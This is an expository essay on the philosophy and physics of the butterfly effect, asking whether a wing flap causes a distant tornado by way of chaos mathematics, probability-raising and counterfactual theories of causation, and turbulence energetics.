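| Digits 31–33 without the flap | Digits 31–33 with the flap | What the flap does |
|---|---|---|
| 011 | 111 | Brings a storm |
| 111 | 011 | Prevents a storm |
| Any of the other six combinations | Never 111 | Nothing, as there is no storm either way |

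Each of the eight combinations has a probability of 1/8, so the chance of a storm is 1/8 with or without the flap. Yet whenever a storm follows the flap, the digits without the flap would have been 011, and there would have been no storm.

The two probabilities are equal because for every starting number at which the flap causes a storm, there is another at which it prevents one. Lorenz supposed that the same is true of real butterflies.

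The example is unrealistic because the flap is exactly the same push every time, so anyone who knew the starting number would know what the flap would do. If we fix the starting number at one where the digits are 011, the chance of a storm is 1 with the flap and 0 without it. The flap leaves the probability unchanged only if we let the starting number vary. Park makes the stronger claim that, for the weather, the probability stays the same even if we hold everything except the butterfly exactly fixed.

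### Holding the rest of the atmosphere fixed

Let k be the exact state of everything in the weather system apart from the butterfly. Park's claim is that, if the tornado is far enough in the future,

P(tornado | flap and k) ≈ P(tornado) ≈ P(tornado | no flap and k)

k still leaves something to chance, because flapping and sitting still are both macro-events, and the exact versions of each eventually lead to different weather. Park compares the two sets of possibilities to two cookies. The sprinkles are the exact movements that lead to a tornado, and the dough is all the other movements. In both cookies the sprinkles are tiny, scattered at random and equally dense, so your chance of hitting one is the same whichever cookie you pick.

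This does not follow from mixing alone. Fixing k exactly leaves a set of states with no volume in the full phase space, just as a line has no area in a plane. The usual formula for conditional probability would then require dividing zero by zero, so Park measures proportions only among the butterfly's possible states.

A region this thin may also fail to spread. Park's example is the baker's map, which stretches a square to twice its width, squashes it to half its height, cuts it down the middle and stacks the two halves. The map is mixing, but a vertical line of starting points keeps getting shorter. Park replies that the butterfly's possible movements can't all lie in shrinking directions if changing only the flap can change the tornado. Park also simulated Lorenz's three equations, starting with a line of states that differed in only one variable, and the line spread over the whole attractor.

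*Conditional mixing in deterministic chaos* (Wormell, 2022) provides some independent support for this. It considers how long a perfect measurement of one quantity in a two-variable chaotic system remains useful for prediction if we know nothing else about the system. Wormell proved that, for a class of baker's maps, the measurement loses its predictive value exponentially fast. In computations for another family of systems, the Lozi maps, its predictive value fell by a factor of about 10,000. However, these systems have only two variables, whereas Park fixes all but a few of an enormous number, so the results make the claim about the weather plausible but don't establish it.

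### Why the starting distribution hardly matters

A butterfly does not make all its possible movements equally often, and nobody knows how likely each one is. Park can ignore this because of an argument by the mathematician Henri Poincaré called the *method of arbitrary functions*.

On a roulette wheel, for example, the red and black pockets are narrow, so a slightly harder spin moves the ball from red to black, and a slightly harder one again moves it back to red. We don't know how likely the croupier is to use each strength of spin. But as long as that likelihood hardly changes between one pocket and the next, red and black come up almost equally often, whatever the croupier's other habits.

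We can calculate how quickly the starting distribution stops mattering in the doubling map. Suppose that starting numbers near 1 are more likely than numbers near 0, with a probability density of 2x. At the outset, the chance that the number is 7/8 or more is 15/64, almost twice the ordinary 1/8. After n steps it is

1/8 + (7/64) × 2⁻ⁿ

The excess over 1/8 halves at every step, so after ten steps the chance is 0.1251. Another smooth density would replace 7/64 with a different number, but the chance would still approach 1/8.

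The same density shows that the flap and the storm are not perfectly independent. With these starting numbers, the flap that adds 2⁻³¹ lowers the probability of a storm at the 30th step by 2⁻³³, or about one in nine billion. Mixing guarantees equal probabilities only in the limit of infinite time. Park accepts this and points out that real data almost never show exact independence either.

Poincaré's argument does not cover starting distributions tailored to the outcome. If every starting number that occurred had 011 as digits 31 to 33, the flap would bring a storm every time. Deterministic laws allow such starts, but to arrange one for the weather, someone would have to know which of a butterfly's movements were sprinkles and control those movements more finely than the spacing of the sprinkles.

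### The sneeze and the flap

If two events are probabilistically independent, it is natural to assume that changing the first would not affect the second. This is right in Park's example, where John sneezes in London just before a tornado touches down in Texas. With everything else held fixed, every way of sneezing or not sneezing leads to the tornado, so its probability is 1 whether or not he sneezes.

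The flap is also independent of the tornado, so the two probabilities alone cannot distinguish it from the sneeze. But the sneeze has no effect on whether the tornado occurs, while the flap can completely change the later weather, though in no consistent direction. Park calls the flap's case *hypersensitivity*. Many changes to the flap would prevent the tornado, but they are so finely mixed with changes that would not prevent it that no correlation appears.

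The same event can be like the sneeze at first and like the flap later. In a variation on the storm example, the first 20 binary digits of the starting number represent the rest of the atmosphere. We hold them fixed, and the last three are 1. Digit 21 is 1 if the butterfly flaps and 0 if it does not. The later digits describe exactly how it moves or sits still, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. There is a storm at any step when the number's first three digits are all 1.

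| Step | Chance of a storm if the butterfly flaps | Chance of a storm if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1 |
| 18 | 1 | 0 |
| 19 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 20 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 21 or later | 1/8 | 1/8 |

At step 17 the storm is already on its way, so the flap doesn't change its probability. At steps 18 to 20, the flap makes a storm more likely. From step 21 onward, whether a storm occurs depends on exactly how the butterfly moved or sat still, but the mere fact that it flapped no longer changes the probability. By then the doubling map has dropped digit 21. In the atmosphere, where two different states never merge, the flap would still affect the exact state of the air, but not the probability of a tornado.

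A real flap might therefore raise or lower the probability of a storm for a while. Nobody has measured how long the change would last, or whether it would ever be large enough to notice. Park allows a month between the flap and the tornado. This is probably long enough for the change to disappear, because in Judt's simulations the two runs differed as much as unrelated weather by day 17.

The flap does not change the probability of a distant tornado, whether or not Pielke is right that friction erases the flap's effect. If he is right, the flap is like the sneeze. If he is wrong, the tornado is hypersensitive to the flap, but its probability is still unchanged.

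### Theories that require a higher probability

Several philosophers have defined causes as events that make their effects more likely. Patrick Suppes proposed a theory of this kind in 1970, in which an earlier event that raises the probability of a later one counts as its cause unless something earlier still explains the connection. In 1995 D. H. Mellor required a cause to give its effect a higher chance than the effect would have had without it. Nancy Cartwright argued in 1979 that we must compare cases that are alike in all the other factors that affect the outcome. If K stands for those background conditions, C causes E only if

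P(E | C and K) > P(E | not C and K)

By this standard, the flap does not cause a distant tornado. Defenders of these theories usually handle awkward cases, such as the barometer and the storm, by describing the background more fully. That does not help here, because Park's two probabilities are about the same even when K is the exact state of the rest of the atmosphere.

A defender could instead describe the flap more fully. The tornado had a probability of 1 given the exact way the butterfly flapped and the exact background. The probability was close to 0 given only that the butterfly did not flap, since tornadoes are rare at any particular place and time. The exact flap therefore seems to raise the probability greatly.

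Park objects that this compares an exact description with a rough one, which gives absurd results in other cases. Suppose you could flip either a penny or a nickel, and you flip the penny and get heads. Given the penny's exact motion, the probability of heads was 1, whereas it would have been 1/2 if you had flipped the nickel. Choosing the penny would then count as a cause of getting heads. Similarly, if lung cancer develops deterministically, smoking would count as a cause of some smokers' *not* developing it. It's hard to see how a defender could accept these results and still claim to be explaining what we mean by a cause.

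The tiny leftover differences in probability are also a problem for these theories. If any increase is enough to make a flap a cause, the verdict can depend on whether the flap raises or lowers the probability of a tornado by one part in nine billion. The direction of that difference depends on details of the starting distribution that nobody knows. A defender who wants a clear verdict has to treat differences this small as zero.

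In 2023, the philosopher Barry Loewer described the butterfly effect as if it involved probability raising, with a flap near Africa altering how likely a Caribbean storm is. Park replies that the mathematics of chaos implies that the flap can make a difference to *whether* the storm occurs but doesn't change its probability. Loewer's description could be correct for a storm that follows soon after the flap, and it is technically true of the tiny differences in probability that remain later. But it doesn't follow that a world with more butterflies has more storms.

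### Two runs or many

Some critics go further and reject the butterfly effect itself because flaps and tornadoes are independent. In one thought experiment, aliens simulate our whole world from January to July twice, once with a certain flap and once without, and find a tornado in Texas only in the run with the flap. The critics object that two runs are far too few to show that the flap caused the tornado. If the aliens repeated the comparison from many slightly different starting states, they would find no correlation between the two, so knowing about the flap would not help anyone predict tornadoes. By contrast, the aliens might well find that the shooting of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914 made New Zealand more likely to be at war in 1917.

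This is a good argument against the claim that flaps cause tornadoes in general, and it explains why nobody could produce a tornado on purpose by disturbing a butterfly. It is much weaker against the claim that this particular tornado would not have happened without this particular flap. The aliens' second run is a perfect control for that claim, identical to the first run except for the flap, rather than a small sample from a large population. Further pairs of runs would be about atmospheres other than ours.

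Everyday cases have the same structure. Suppose you bet on heads and the coin lands tails. Your chance of winning was 1/2 whichever side you chose, so betting on heads did not make you more likely to lose. But given how the coin landed, you would have won if you had chosen tails, and most people would say you lost because you chose heads.

Defenders of probability-raising theories can answer the coin example by including the way the coin landed in the background conditions, so that your choice raises the chance of losing from 0 to 1. They can't do the same for the butterfly, because the rest of the atmosphere doesn't determine by itself whether a flap will bring a tornado. That also depends on exactly how the butterfly flaps, or how it would have sat still if it hadn't flapped.

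### Is probability only ignorance?

Determinism raises a more basic objection to using probability here. In a deterministic world, the present state already settles whether there will be a tornado next month. Someone who knew that state exactly and could calculate without limit would give the tornado a probability of 0 or 1. Any probability in between seems to measure only our ignorance. If so, the flap's failure to change the probability is a fact about our knowledge, and a theory that defines causes by probabilities makes causation depend on what we don't know.

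In *A butterfly's view of probability*, an essay on LessWrong, Gabriel Wu defines an event's probability using the proportion of possible worlds within some small distance of ours in which it occurs. If the distance is small enough, the proportion is 0 or 1, because too little time has passed for chaos to produce different outcomes. If the distance is large, the comparison includes worlds that have little in common with ours. Wu expects the proportion to stay nearly constant over a wide range of distances in between, and takes that value as the event's probability.

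The doubling map has such a range. Of the numbers within 2⁻⁴⁰ of the actual starting number, almost always either all or none lead to a storm at the 30th step. Of the numbers within 2⁻²⁰ of it, very nearly 1/8 lead to a storm at that step.

Readers of the essay raised two main objections. One was that probability belongs to an observer's picture of the world, not to the world itself. The other was that "proportion" has no clear meaning until we decide how much weight each nearby world gets, and there is no way to weight them all equally in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Poincaré's argument greatly weakens the second objection, since any smooth weighting gives nearly the same answer, but we still have to assume that the weighting is smooth.

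*(Some) Weather Probabilities are Ontic and Objective* (Franklin 2025) also relies on the convergence of distributions, but does not assume the world is deterministic. Nearly any spread of starting states ends up as the same distribution. In Lorenz's three equations, for instance, the chance that the fluid is turning in a given direction approaches 1/2 from almost any starting distribution. People who begin with different information should therefore arrive at the same probabilities, which also match how often things happen. Franklin argues that outside disturbances and quantum effects provide the initial spread, and that they would knock a real system out of any finely tuned starting state.

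Franklin makes this argument only for some medium-range predictions. A forecast for tomorrow still depends heavily on what the forecasters have measured. The question also matters in lawsuits over climate damage, which involve comparing the probability of extreme weather with and without past emissions.

If Franklin is right, it is a fact about the atmosphere that the flap doesn't change the probability of a distant tornado, and the complaint about ignorance fails. But an objective probability describes what happens across many starting states, and the tornado in Texas came from only one of them. Someone can therefore accept that the probability is objective and still think it is the wrong thing to consider when asking what caused a particular tornado.

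## Would the tornado have failed to occur without the flap?

We can ask what would have happened if the butterfly had sat still, instead of how probable the tornado was. In *Causation*, Lewis (1973) built a theory on questions of this form. He started from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who wrote of a cause that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed".

### The closest worlds without a flap

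Lewis explains sentences about what would have happened by comparing *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things could have been. One world is closer to ours than another if it resembles ours more overall. "If A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true if some world with both A and C is closer to ours than any world with A but without C. If several worlds with A tie for closest, C must hold in all of them.

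An event e *depends causally* on a separate event c if e would have occurred had c occurred, and would not have occurred had c not occurred. If both events actually happened, the first condition holds automatically, because the world most similar to ours is our own, so we only need to check whether e would have occurred without c. The event c is a *cause* of e if a chain of events leads from c to e, with each event depending causally on the one before.

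The closest world without the flap has the same history as ours until just before the butterfly moved, when a tiny violation of the laws of nature keeps its wings still. Lewis accepts the violation because without it, under deterministic laws, the two worlds would have to differ all the way back in time. Comparing the closest world with ours is much like running a twin experiment.

On Lewis's account, a similar tornado in Texas would do little to make a world without the flap closer to ours. If that resemblance counted, the closest worlds without the flap would be the ones where the butterfly happened to sit still in a way that still led to the tornado, and the tornado would not depend on the flap. Lewis did not say exactly how to weigh similarities, but he gave special weight to exact matches over large regions, and after a month the air in the two worlds would not match exactly anywhere.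 Park also strongly favors exact matches over approximate ones.

### A few stray tornadoes

The butterfly could have stayed still in many different ways, and Lewis's theory gives no reason to count any one of them as the closest to what actually happened. If the weather is mixing, a small fraction of them lead to a tornado at the same place and time anyway. Lewis counts the claim "the tornado would not have occurred without the flap" as true only if none of them do, so on a strict reading the claim is false.

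The same standard would rule out almost every claim about what would have happened, because a single unlikely possibility would be enough to make the claim false. Park gives the example of an ice cube left on a kitchen counter. We say it would melt, but in a minuscule proportion of the possible arrangements of its molecules, it would get colder instead.

Park describes several ways philosophers have dealt with this. Robert Stalnaker holds that there is always just one closest world. If that world has no tornado, as is very likely, the sentence about the butterfly is true, although nobody can check. Dorothy Edgington thinks such a sentence has no truth value when its "if" part is false, but that we can still accept it to the extent that the outcome is probable given the "if" part. Alan Hájek thinks most such sentences are false, but that we can legitimately assert them in ordinary conversation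 when the outcome is highly probable.

These proposals all let us say that the tornado would not have occurred without the flap, but they differ on whether that statement is true. This is a problem for a theory that defines causation by the truth of such statements. If Hájek is right and we keep Lewis's definition, almost nothing causally depends on anything else. Park avoids the problem by including probability in the definition. When A and B have both occurred, B depends on A if, had A not occurred, B *very probably* would not have occurred. Under this definition, the tornado depends on the flap.

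The claim that the tornado would not have occurred without the flap is harder to accept than the claim that the ice cube would have melted. Physics gives us a reason to expect ice to melt, but a still butterfly does nothing to prevent tornadoes. A tornado at that place and time is improbable only because tornadoes are rare. A lottery is a better comparison. Many people would hesitate to say "if you had bought a ticket, you would have lost", and would prefer "you would almost certainly have lost". Park's definition requires only the more cautious claim, that without the flap the tornado would almost certainly not have occurred.

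The tornado was just as improbable *with* the flap, so if we judged both cases by probability, we would not expect a tornado in either. The tornado counts as depending on the flap because we use what actually happened for the case with the flap and probabilities for the case without it. This relies on the principle that "if A, then C" is true whenever A and C both occur. Some philosophers reject the principle because it makes odd sentences true. Lee Walters and Robert Williams replied that it follows from combinations of less disputed principles, so rejecting it would mean giving up some of those too. Park also thinks it is reasonable to treat the two cases differently, since we have to consider other worlds only when we ask about something that did not happen.

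### How much of the tornado would have to change?

So far "the tornado" has meant a tornado at a particular place and time. Describing the event more broadly can reverse the answer. Texas has 254 counties and usually gets more than 100 tornadoes a year. For a rough calculation, suppose it gets 125, scattered evenly and independently over the counties and the hours of the year.

| What happened | Its ordinary chance | What would have happened without the flap |
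|---|---|---|
| A tornado in a certain county in a certain hour | About 1 in 18,000 | Very probably no such tornado |
| A tornado somewhere in Texas on a certain day | About 29% | Probably none, but there could easily have been one |
| At least one tornado in Texas in a certain year | Practically 100% | At least one anyway |

Real tornadoes come in outbreaks and are most common on spring afternoons, so the chance of one in a given county and hour is sometimes much higher than 1 in 18,000. It would usually still be low enough to justify Park's "very probably", whereas a year without any tornadoes in Texas is hardly conceivable. A flap a month earlier therefore makes a difference to whether this county has a tornado at this hour, but not to whether Texas has one this year.

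A probable event can still be sensitive to the flap. Park considers sunshine over a patch of the Mojave Desert. A few of the ways a butterfly could have moved long before would have led to clouds there, so a different movement could have prevented the sunshine. Park calls this possibility *counterfactual sensitivity*, which is much easier to satisfy than dependence. In the desert example, we should still expect sunshine if we know only that the butterfly did not flap.

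In 1973 Lewis warned against confusing an event with a description of it. Socrates died by poison in prison. If he had escaped and been eaten by a lion, "the death of Socrates" would have described a different event. Likewise, without the flap Texas would still have had tornadoes that year, but not this one. So we can say that the flap made a difference to this tornado without claiming that it affected whether Texas had any.

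Whether the tornado would have occurred without the flap depends partly on how different a tornado could be and still be this one. Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, argues that such questions have no determinate answer. He once postponed a seminar talk from October to December instead of canceling it, because he wanted that very event to take place. Yet we also say that hanging caused the death of the outlaw Ned Kelly, even though he would have died eventually anyway, because any other death would have been a different event. Lewis thinks we are entitled to treat the talk as an event that can survive large changes and the death as one that can't.

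This indecision matters most when the flap comes shortly before the tornado. In Markowski's simulations of supercells, rearranging the gusts shifted the tornadoes by some kilometers and minutes, but every storm still produced one. If a butterfly on the morning of the tornado made only that much difference, we could say either that it moved the tornado or that it replaced one tornado with another. The choice hardly matters if the flap came a month earlier, because without the flap the whole storm system would almost certainly have been different. Even a tornado that struck the same county in the same hour would have come from another storm, and it would be natural to call it a different tornado.

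### Causes with backups

Philosophers usually treat dependence as enough for causation, or nearly enough, but not as necessary for it. The standard reason is that some causes have backups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two assassins who take aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him, and the other, seeing her pull the trigger, does not shoot. The first assassin is clearly a cause of the death, even though the death does not depend on her taking aim, since her partner would have killed the dictator anyway.

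Lewis meant his chains to handle such cases. By the time the bullet is in the air, the partner has already decided not to shoot, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on the first assassin's taking aim. There is no similar chain from the partner to the death.

Other backups are harder to deal with. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's then flies through the place where the bottle was. Even when Suzy's rock is in mid-air, the breaking of the bottle doesn't depend on it, because Billy's rock would break the bottle if hers didn't. So Suzy's throw broke the bottle even though no chain of dependence leads from the throw to the breaking.

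Causation does not require dependence, so showing that an event does not depend on the flap would not prove that the flap didn't cause it. Even without this tornado, Texas would have had others that year, much as Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. But that does not support the claim that the flap didn't cause this particular tornado. Other butterflies aren't backups as Billy is, since none of them was about to cause the same tornado if this one sat still. In supercooled water, by contrast, if one speck of dust does not start the freezing, another soon will.

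If dependence is enough for causation, and we accept Park's version of dependence, the flap is a cause of the tornado. Park regards this as solid but not conclusive support for calling the flap a cause. The main doubts about whether dependence is enough concern cases, still controversial, in which one event prevents something that would have prevented another event.

### Wiggling the flap

Lewis concluded from the case of Suzy's throw that he needed a new theory, which he published in 2000 and expanded in 2004. Without her throw, the bottle would have broken slightly later and in a slightly different way. Lewis did not want to decide whether that would have been the same event, so he introduced the neutral term *alteration*. An alteration of an event is either a slightly different version of it or a similar event that could have happened in its place.

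One event *influences* another if a substantial range of not-too-distant alterations of the first would have led to different alterations of the second. Lewis compares this to finding out how a complicated machine works by wiggling one part and watching which others move. If Suzy had thrown a heavier rock or aimed at the bottle's neck, the bottle would have broken differently, whereas similar changes to Billy's throw would have left the breaking almost exactly the same. Lewis now defines a cause as an event linked to its effect by a chain of influence.

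The flap easily counts as a cause of the tornado on this theory. Lewis does not require similar changes in the cause to lead to similar changes in the effect, so it doesn't matter that nearly identical flaps lead to completely different weather. The trouble is that everything else that happened in the atmosphere that afternoon counts as a cause too. After enough time, nearly every event in the weather is sensitive to nearly every earlier one, which Park calls *counterfactual rampancy*. The theory therefore makes practically all earlier weather a cause of practically all later weather.

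Lewis saw a mild version of this problem. A distant planet's gravity very slightly changes the path of Suzy's rock, and so how the bottle breaks. He replied that we can ignore negligible differences, just as we call a box empty when it has a little dust in it. He also said that influence comes in degrees, so Suzy's throw is much more of a cause than the planet. Neither reply works for weather a month after a flap, because by then the flap's effect is no longer negligible and is about as large as that of a thunderstorm on the same afternoon as the flap.

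The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related objection by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. In his example, rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. The rain affects when and how the forest burns, but Bennett considers it common sense that the rain caused the delay and not the fire. Similarly, if a flap an hour before a tornado shifts its path by ten meters, we might say that the flap affected where the tornado went without causing it. This distinction is harder to draw for a flap a month earlier, because without that flap there would very probably have been no tornado there to shift.

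Schaffer (2001) argues in *Causation, influence, and effluence* that influence is neither sufficient nor necessary for causation. In his example, Pam is in a room with one button, Bob is in another with a huge switchboard, and Vic is covered in electrodes. Pam presses the button while Bob just watches, and Vic is electrocuted. Pam, not Bob, causes the electrocution, but Bob's watching has enormous influence on it, since with small movements he could have strengthened the current or sent it through different electrodes. Pam's pressing has little influence, because Vic gets the same shock whichever finger she uses.

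Schaffer then reduces Pam's influence further. Suppose Bob will step in if she delays by even a millisecond, and her button was connected only at the moment she pressed it. Then acting differently could have delayed the shock by a millisecond at most. In a version with magic spells instead of wires, her influence is zero, yet she still causes the outcome.

A defender of Lewis could accept that Bob's watching is a cause. Schaffer replies that this would undermine other uses of the idea of causation, such as explaining what it is to see something. For example, a patient in a laboratory might hallucinate a man just like Bob at the moment Bob happens to walk in. Bob could change the hallucination by turning a dial, so he has plenty of influence over it, but the patient does not see him.

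Bob's case differs from the butterfly's because Vic's electrocution does not depend on Bob's watching in the 1973 sense. If Bob had not been watching, Pam would still have pressed the button and Vic would still have been electrocuted. The tornado, however, does depend on the flap in Park's version of that sense. Schaffer's example is therefore a good reason not to call the flap a cause merely because of its influence, but it does not refute the argument from dependence. Schaffer himself thinks Lewis went wrong by leaving out the physical process that runs from Pam's hand to Vic.

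### A chain of short steps

One argument that the flap caused the tornado relies on the chain of events in the month between them. The flap moves some air, which disturbs a gust, which changes a cloud, and so on until the tornado forms. If each event causes the next, and causation carries over from link to link, then the flap caused the tornado.

Park agrees that such a chain exists. If we describe the atmosphere at each moment finely enough to capture the small differences left by the flap, each description makes the next one highly probable. But a long chain can be improbable even when each link is highly probable. If a chain has one link for every hour of a 30-day month, and each link independently has a 99% chance of holding, the chance that all 720 hold is only about 1 in 1,400. If the atmosphere ever returned to a state that fit the same fine description, the weather would almost certainly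 take a different course afterward, because differences too small for the description to capture would grow.

We can describe the tornado's recent causes in ordinary terms. Air near the ground was much warmer than the air above it, partly because warm air had drifted in from the Gulf of Mexico. As we trace the causes further back, we have to describe the weather in more and more detail to find anything that made the tornado more likely, until we are no longer describing clouds and winds at all.

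In the doubling map, for example, the storm depends on binary digits 31 to 33 of the starting number. Ten steps before the storm, those digits are in places 11 to 13, and twenty steps before, they are in places 21 to 23. Someone who can see only the first 13 digits can trace the storm back ten steps and no further, even though each exact state leads to the next from the start.

Philosophers also disagree about whether an event that causes a second event always causes whatever the second event causes. In an example by the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and walks on. The boulder caused the ducking, and the ducking is why the hiker could walk on, but it sounds wrong to say that the boulder caused the hiker to walk on. Lewis insists that it did. He thinks we are misled because boulders generally stop hikers, and he points out that historians trace causal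 chains in this way. Over long periods they have little choice, because nobody knows what would have happened otherwise.

Some apparent causal chains also fail because the effect in one link is not the cause in the next. Suppose the flap makes a cloud form at 2:03 instead of 2:07, and the cloud later shades a field. If the field would have been in shade by then either way, the flap caused the cloud to form at 2:03, but the shade depended only on there being a cloud. To avoid such gaps between the flap and the tornado, we would have to follow exact differences in the air, which again means comparing the world with the flap to the world without it. The chain makes it easier to picture how the tornado could depend on the flap, but it is not separate evidence that it does.

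### Should the rest of the world stay the same?

All of these arguments hold everything except the flap fixed. *Does butterfly affect?*, a LessWrong essay by someone who works on complex systems, disputes this approach. It accepts the butterfly effect in idealized mathematical models but argues that there is "no reasonable sense" in which a butterfly can cause a hurricane in the real world. Quantum events, influences from space and other outside disturbances constantly affect real systems. The essay proposes considering the whole range of possible worlds that such disturbances produce, and asking how far the butterfly shifts that range. It argues that the shift would typically be too small to stand out from the background noise.

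The essay attributes this method to Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his mathematical theory of causation. A reader objected that Pearl's counterfactual method instead removes the butterfly and holds everything else fixed, including the random disturbances. The author replied that Pearl compares one disturbance with an average over all the others. The reader answered that Pearl calls this an *interventional* question, not a counterfactual one.

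We can write the weather as W = f(F, U), where F is 1 if the butterfly flaps and 0 if it doesn't, and U is everything else that affects the weather. To answer the interventional question, we set F to 0 or 1 and average W over all the values U might take. For the counterfactual question, we use what actually happened to narrow down U, then keep U as it was, change F from 1 to 0 and work out W again.

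The reader's illustration was adding up a long list of numbers to see whether the total is odd or even. Suppose the flap adds 1, and the other numbers are equally likely to have an odd or an even sum. The total then has a 1/2 chance of being odd with or without the flap, so intervening on the flap does not change the odds. But the outcome still depends on the flap. If the flap occurred and the total was odd, the other numbers must have had an even sum, so the total would have been even without the flap.

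Nobody can work out U for the weather in enough detail to be certain, so the best available answer to the counterfactual question is Park's "very probably". The counterfactual question is still the right one to ask about a tornado that has already happened. Someone deciding whether to release a butterfly next week should ask the interventional question instead, because nobody yet knows what the other disturbances will be.

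Equal probabilities could not distinguish the flap from John's sneeze. Averaging over the background has the same weakness, because it can't distinguish the Texan tornado from one on a planet too far away for the flap's influence to have reached it in time, even at the speed of light.

Park uses such a planet to criticize Barry Loewer's proposal to hold the background fixed only in rough outline. If we keep only the outline of that planet's weather and let it run forward again, the tornado probably won't appear. The proposal then implies that the tornado probably wouldn't have occurred if a butterfly on Earth had sat still, which is absurd. If we instead hold the distant atmosphere fixed in every detail, the tornado occurs whether or not the butterfly flaps.

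One reader of the essay thought that "noise" was just a name for effects that we can't or don't calculate, not a separate thing in the world. If so, the disturbances had definite values on the day of the flap, and there is nothing strange about holding them fixed. The essay's reply to a similar point was that its argument concerns systems with real randomness, whatever the source.

### A flap lost in thermal noise

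The participants in that exchange did not discuss thermal noise, but the same distinction appears to explain an ambiguity in the shell-model experiments. When two runs have different noise, their backgrounds differ, and comparing them suggests that a flap weaker than the noise would not noticeably change the range of possible weather. If the runs share the same noise, the background stays fixed and the later flow should still depend on the disturbance.

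If this is right, the relevant comparison for a tornado that has already happened is the one with the same noise. Pielke and colleagues would be right only if the difference disappeared in that comparison.

In real air, however, we can't hold all the noise fixed, because the flap changes how the molecules move. We can assume the molecules were in the same places just before the flap, but the later noise is partly an effect of the flap.

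If the noise is truly random, perhaps because of quantum mechanics, the case that the tornado depended on the flap is weaker. Without the flap, the molecules would be in different places and have different collisions, so it's unclear what it would mean for the same random events to happen. And if we could run the month again from exactly the same state, flap included, the tornado would very probably not occur. So although it very probably would not have occurred without the flap, this doesn't show that the flap made any difference.

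Lewis later proposed a stricter test for a world with real chance, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It requires that the effect would have had a *much lower* chance of occurring without the cause than it actually had. If random events had a month to reshape the weather, the tornado's chance just after the flap was about as low as it would have been without the flap, so the flap fails the test.

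## Is setting off a storm the same as producing it?

Many people would refuse to call a wing flap a cause of a tornado because the flap is so weak, even if they accepted that the tornado would not have occurred without it. An insect wing that beats 25 times a second needs at most about 40 milliwatts, so one flap of a pair of wings takes about three thousandths of a joule. In *Kinetic Energy of Tornadoes in the United States*, Fricker and Elsner (2015) estimated the energy of tornadoes from how much of each path suffered each level of damage and a typical wind speed for that level. Half of the tornadoes exceeded 62.1 billion joules, which equals about 20 trillion flaps, or some 25,000 years of flapping at full power. The most powerful one percent exceeded 31.9 trillion joules.

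But proponents of the butterfly effect don't claim that the butterfly supplies this energy. A storm gets most of its energy from warm, moist air. When a kilogram of water vapor condenses, it releases about 2.5 million joules of heat, so 25 tonnes release as much energy as the median tornado contains. A large thunderstorm condenses thousands of times that amount, although only a small part of the heat becomes wind. The storm also draws on wind shear, the change in wind between the ground and the air higher up. Shear sets the air rolling about a horizontal axis, and the storm's updraft tilts this rolling air upright.

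Pielke and his coauthors accept this view when they ask whether so small a disturbance could convert energy already available in the air. So the ratio of 20 trillion is not by itself evidence against a flap setting off a tornado.

### How a difference grows without a supply of its own

The flap doesn't release the air's energy in the way that a match releases the energy in wood. What grows after the flap is the difference between two possible histories of the atmosphere, and simple algebra shows where the energy of this difference comes from. If u₁ and u₂ are the wind velocities at the same place in the two histories, then

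½|u₁|² + ½|u₂|² = ½|u₂ − u₁|² + u₁·u₂

The left side is the combined kinetic energy of the two winds per kilogram of air. On the right, ½|u₂ − u₁|² is the energy of the difference between them, and u₁·u₂ measures how closely they agree. If both winds blow east at 10 meters per second, the total is 100 joules per kilogram, all of it from u₁·u₂. If one blows north instead at the same speed, the total is still 100, but the energy of the difference has risen from zero to 100, although neither wind has gained energy.

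Ge, Rolland and Vassilicos (2023), in *The production of uncertainty in three-dimensional Navier-Stokes turbulence*, derived the rate of this transfer from the equations for a viscous fluid. The rate depends on how the flow compresses and stretches. If a wind slows by 1 meter per second over every 10 meters along its path, air moving slightly faster than its surroundings keeps arriving where the surrounding air is slower. Its excess speed therefore grows by about 10% a second, leaving aside pressure and friction. Where the wind speeds up along its path, the excess shrinks. In simulations on a grid of 512 points in each direction, compression outweighed stretching on average, and the difference grew.

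Most of the growth in a flap's effect happens in a few places. The transfer is close to zero at a typical point, and rare, violent compressions account for much of the total. In *The prediction of extreme uncertainty-production events in three-dimensional Navier-Stokes turbulence*, Ge, Rolland and Vassilicos (2026) tried to forecast where these events would occur. Knowing how fast the flow was deforming helped, but they could not get stable probabilities where both deformation and rotation were near average. The surrounding flow therefore largely determines where a flap's effect grows.

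The average transfer also stays the same if we swap the original and disturbed flows. The difference between them grows in the same way whether the flap prevents a tornado or leads to one, so the energy of that difference does not show that the flap is the source of a storm.

The difference exists only as a comparison between two histories, so it does not travel from Brazil to Texas as an object would. An aircraft could follow a dust cloud across the Atlantic, but it could not follow the difference, because only one of the histories is real. The region where the histories differ spreads, but in each history the Texan air responds to the air around it. If creating a tornado means supplying its energy or its shape, Pielke is right that a flap can't create one, whether or not friction erases the flap's effect.

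### Dependence without production

In *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), Ned Hall argued that "cause" covers two relations. One is counterfactual dependence. The other is *production*, in which one event helps to generate another through a connected physical process. Hall holds that production obeys three principles that dependence violates. First, if A produces B and B produces C, then A produces C. Second, an unbroken series of events through space and time connects a producer to what it produces. Third, whether a process is productive depends only on the process itself and the laws of nature, not on what else is going on nearby.

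Suzy's rock produces the broken bottle, but the breaking does not depend on her throw, because Billy's rock was right behind and would have broken the bottle anyway. Hall illustrates the reverse, dependence without production, with Suzy and Billy as pilots. Suzy is on her way to bomb a target when Billy, hundreds of miles away, shoots down an enemy fighter that would otherwise have shot her down. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but nothing passes from the shot to Suzy's plane, and she never knows about it. Hall calls this *double prevention*, because Billy prevented something that would have prevented the bombing.

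Chaos poses a problem for Hall's tentative definition of production. He calls a set of simultaneous events *sufficient* for a later event if the laws guarantee the later event when only those events occur at that time. The set is *minimally* sufficient if no smaller part of it is sufficient. In simple cases, there is only one minimally sufficient set at each moment, and its members produce the later event.

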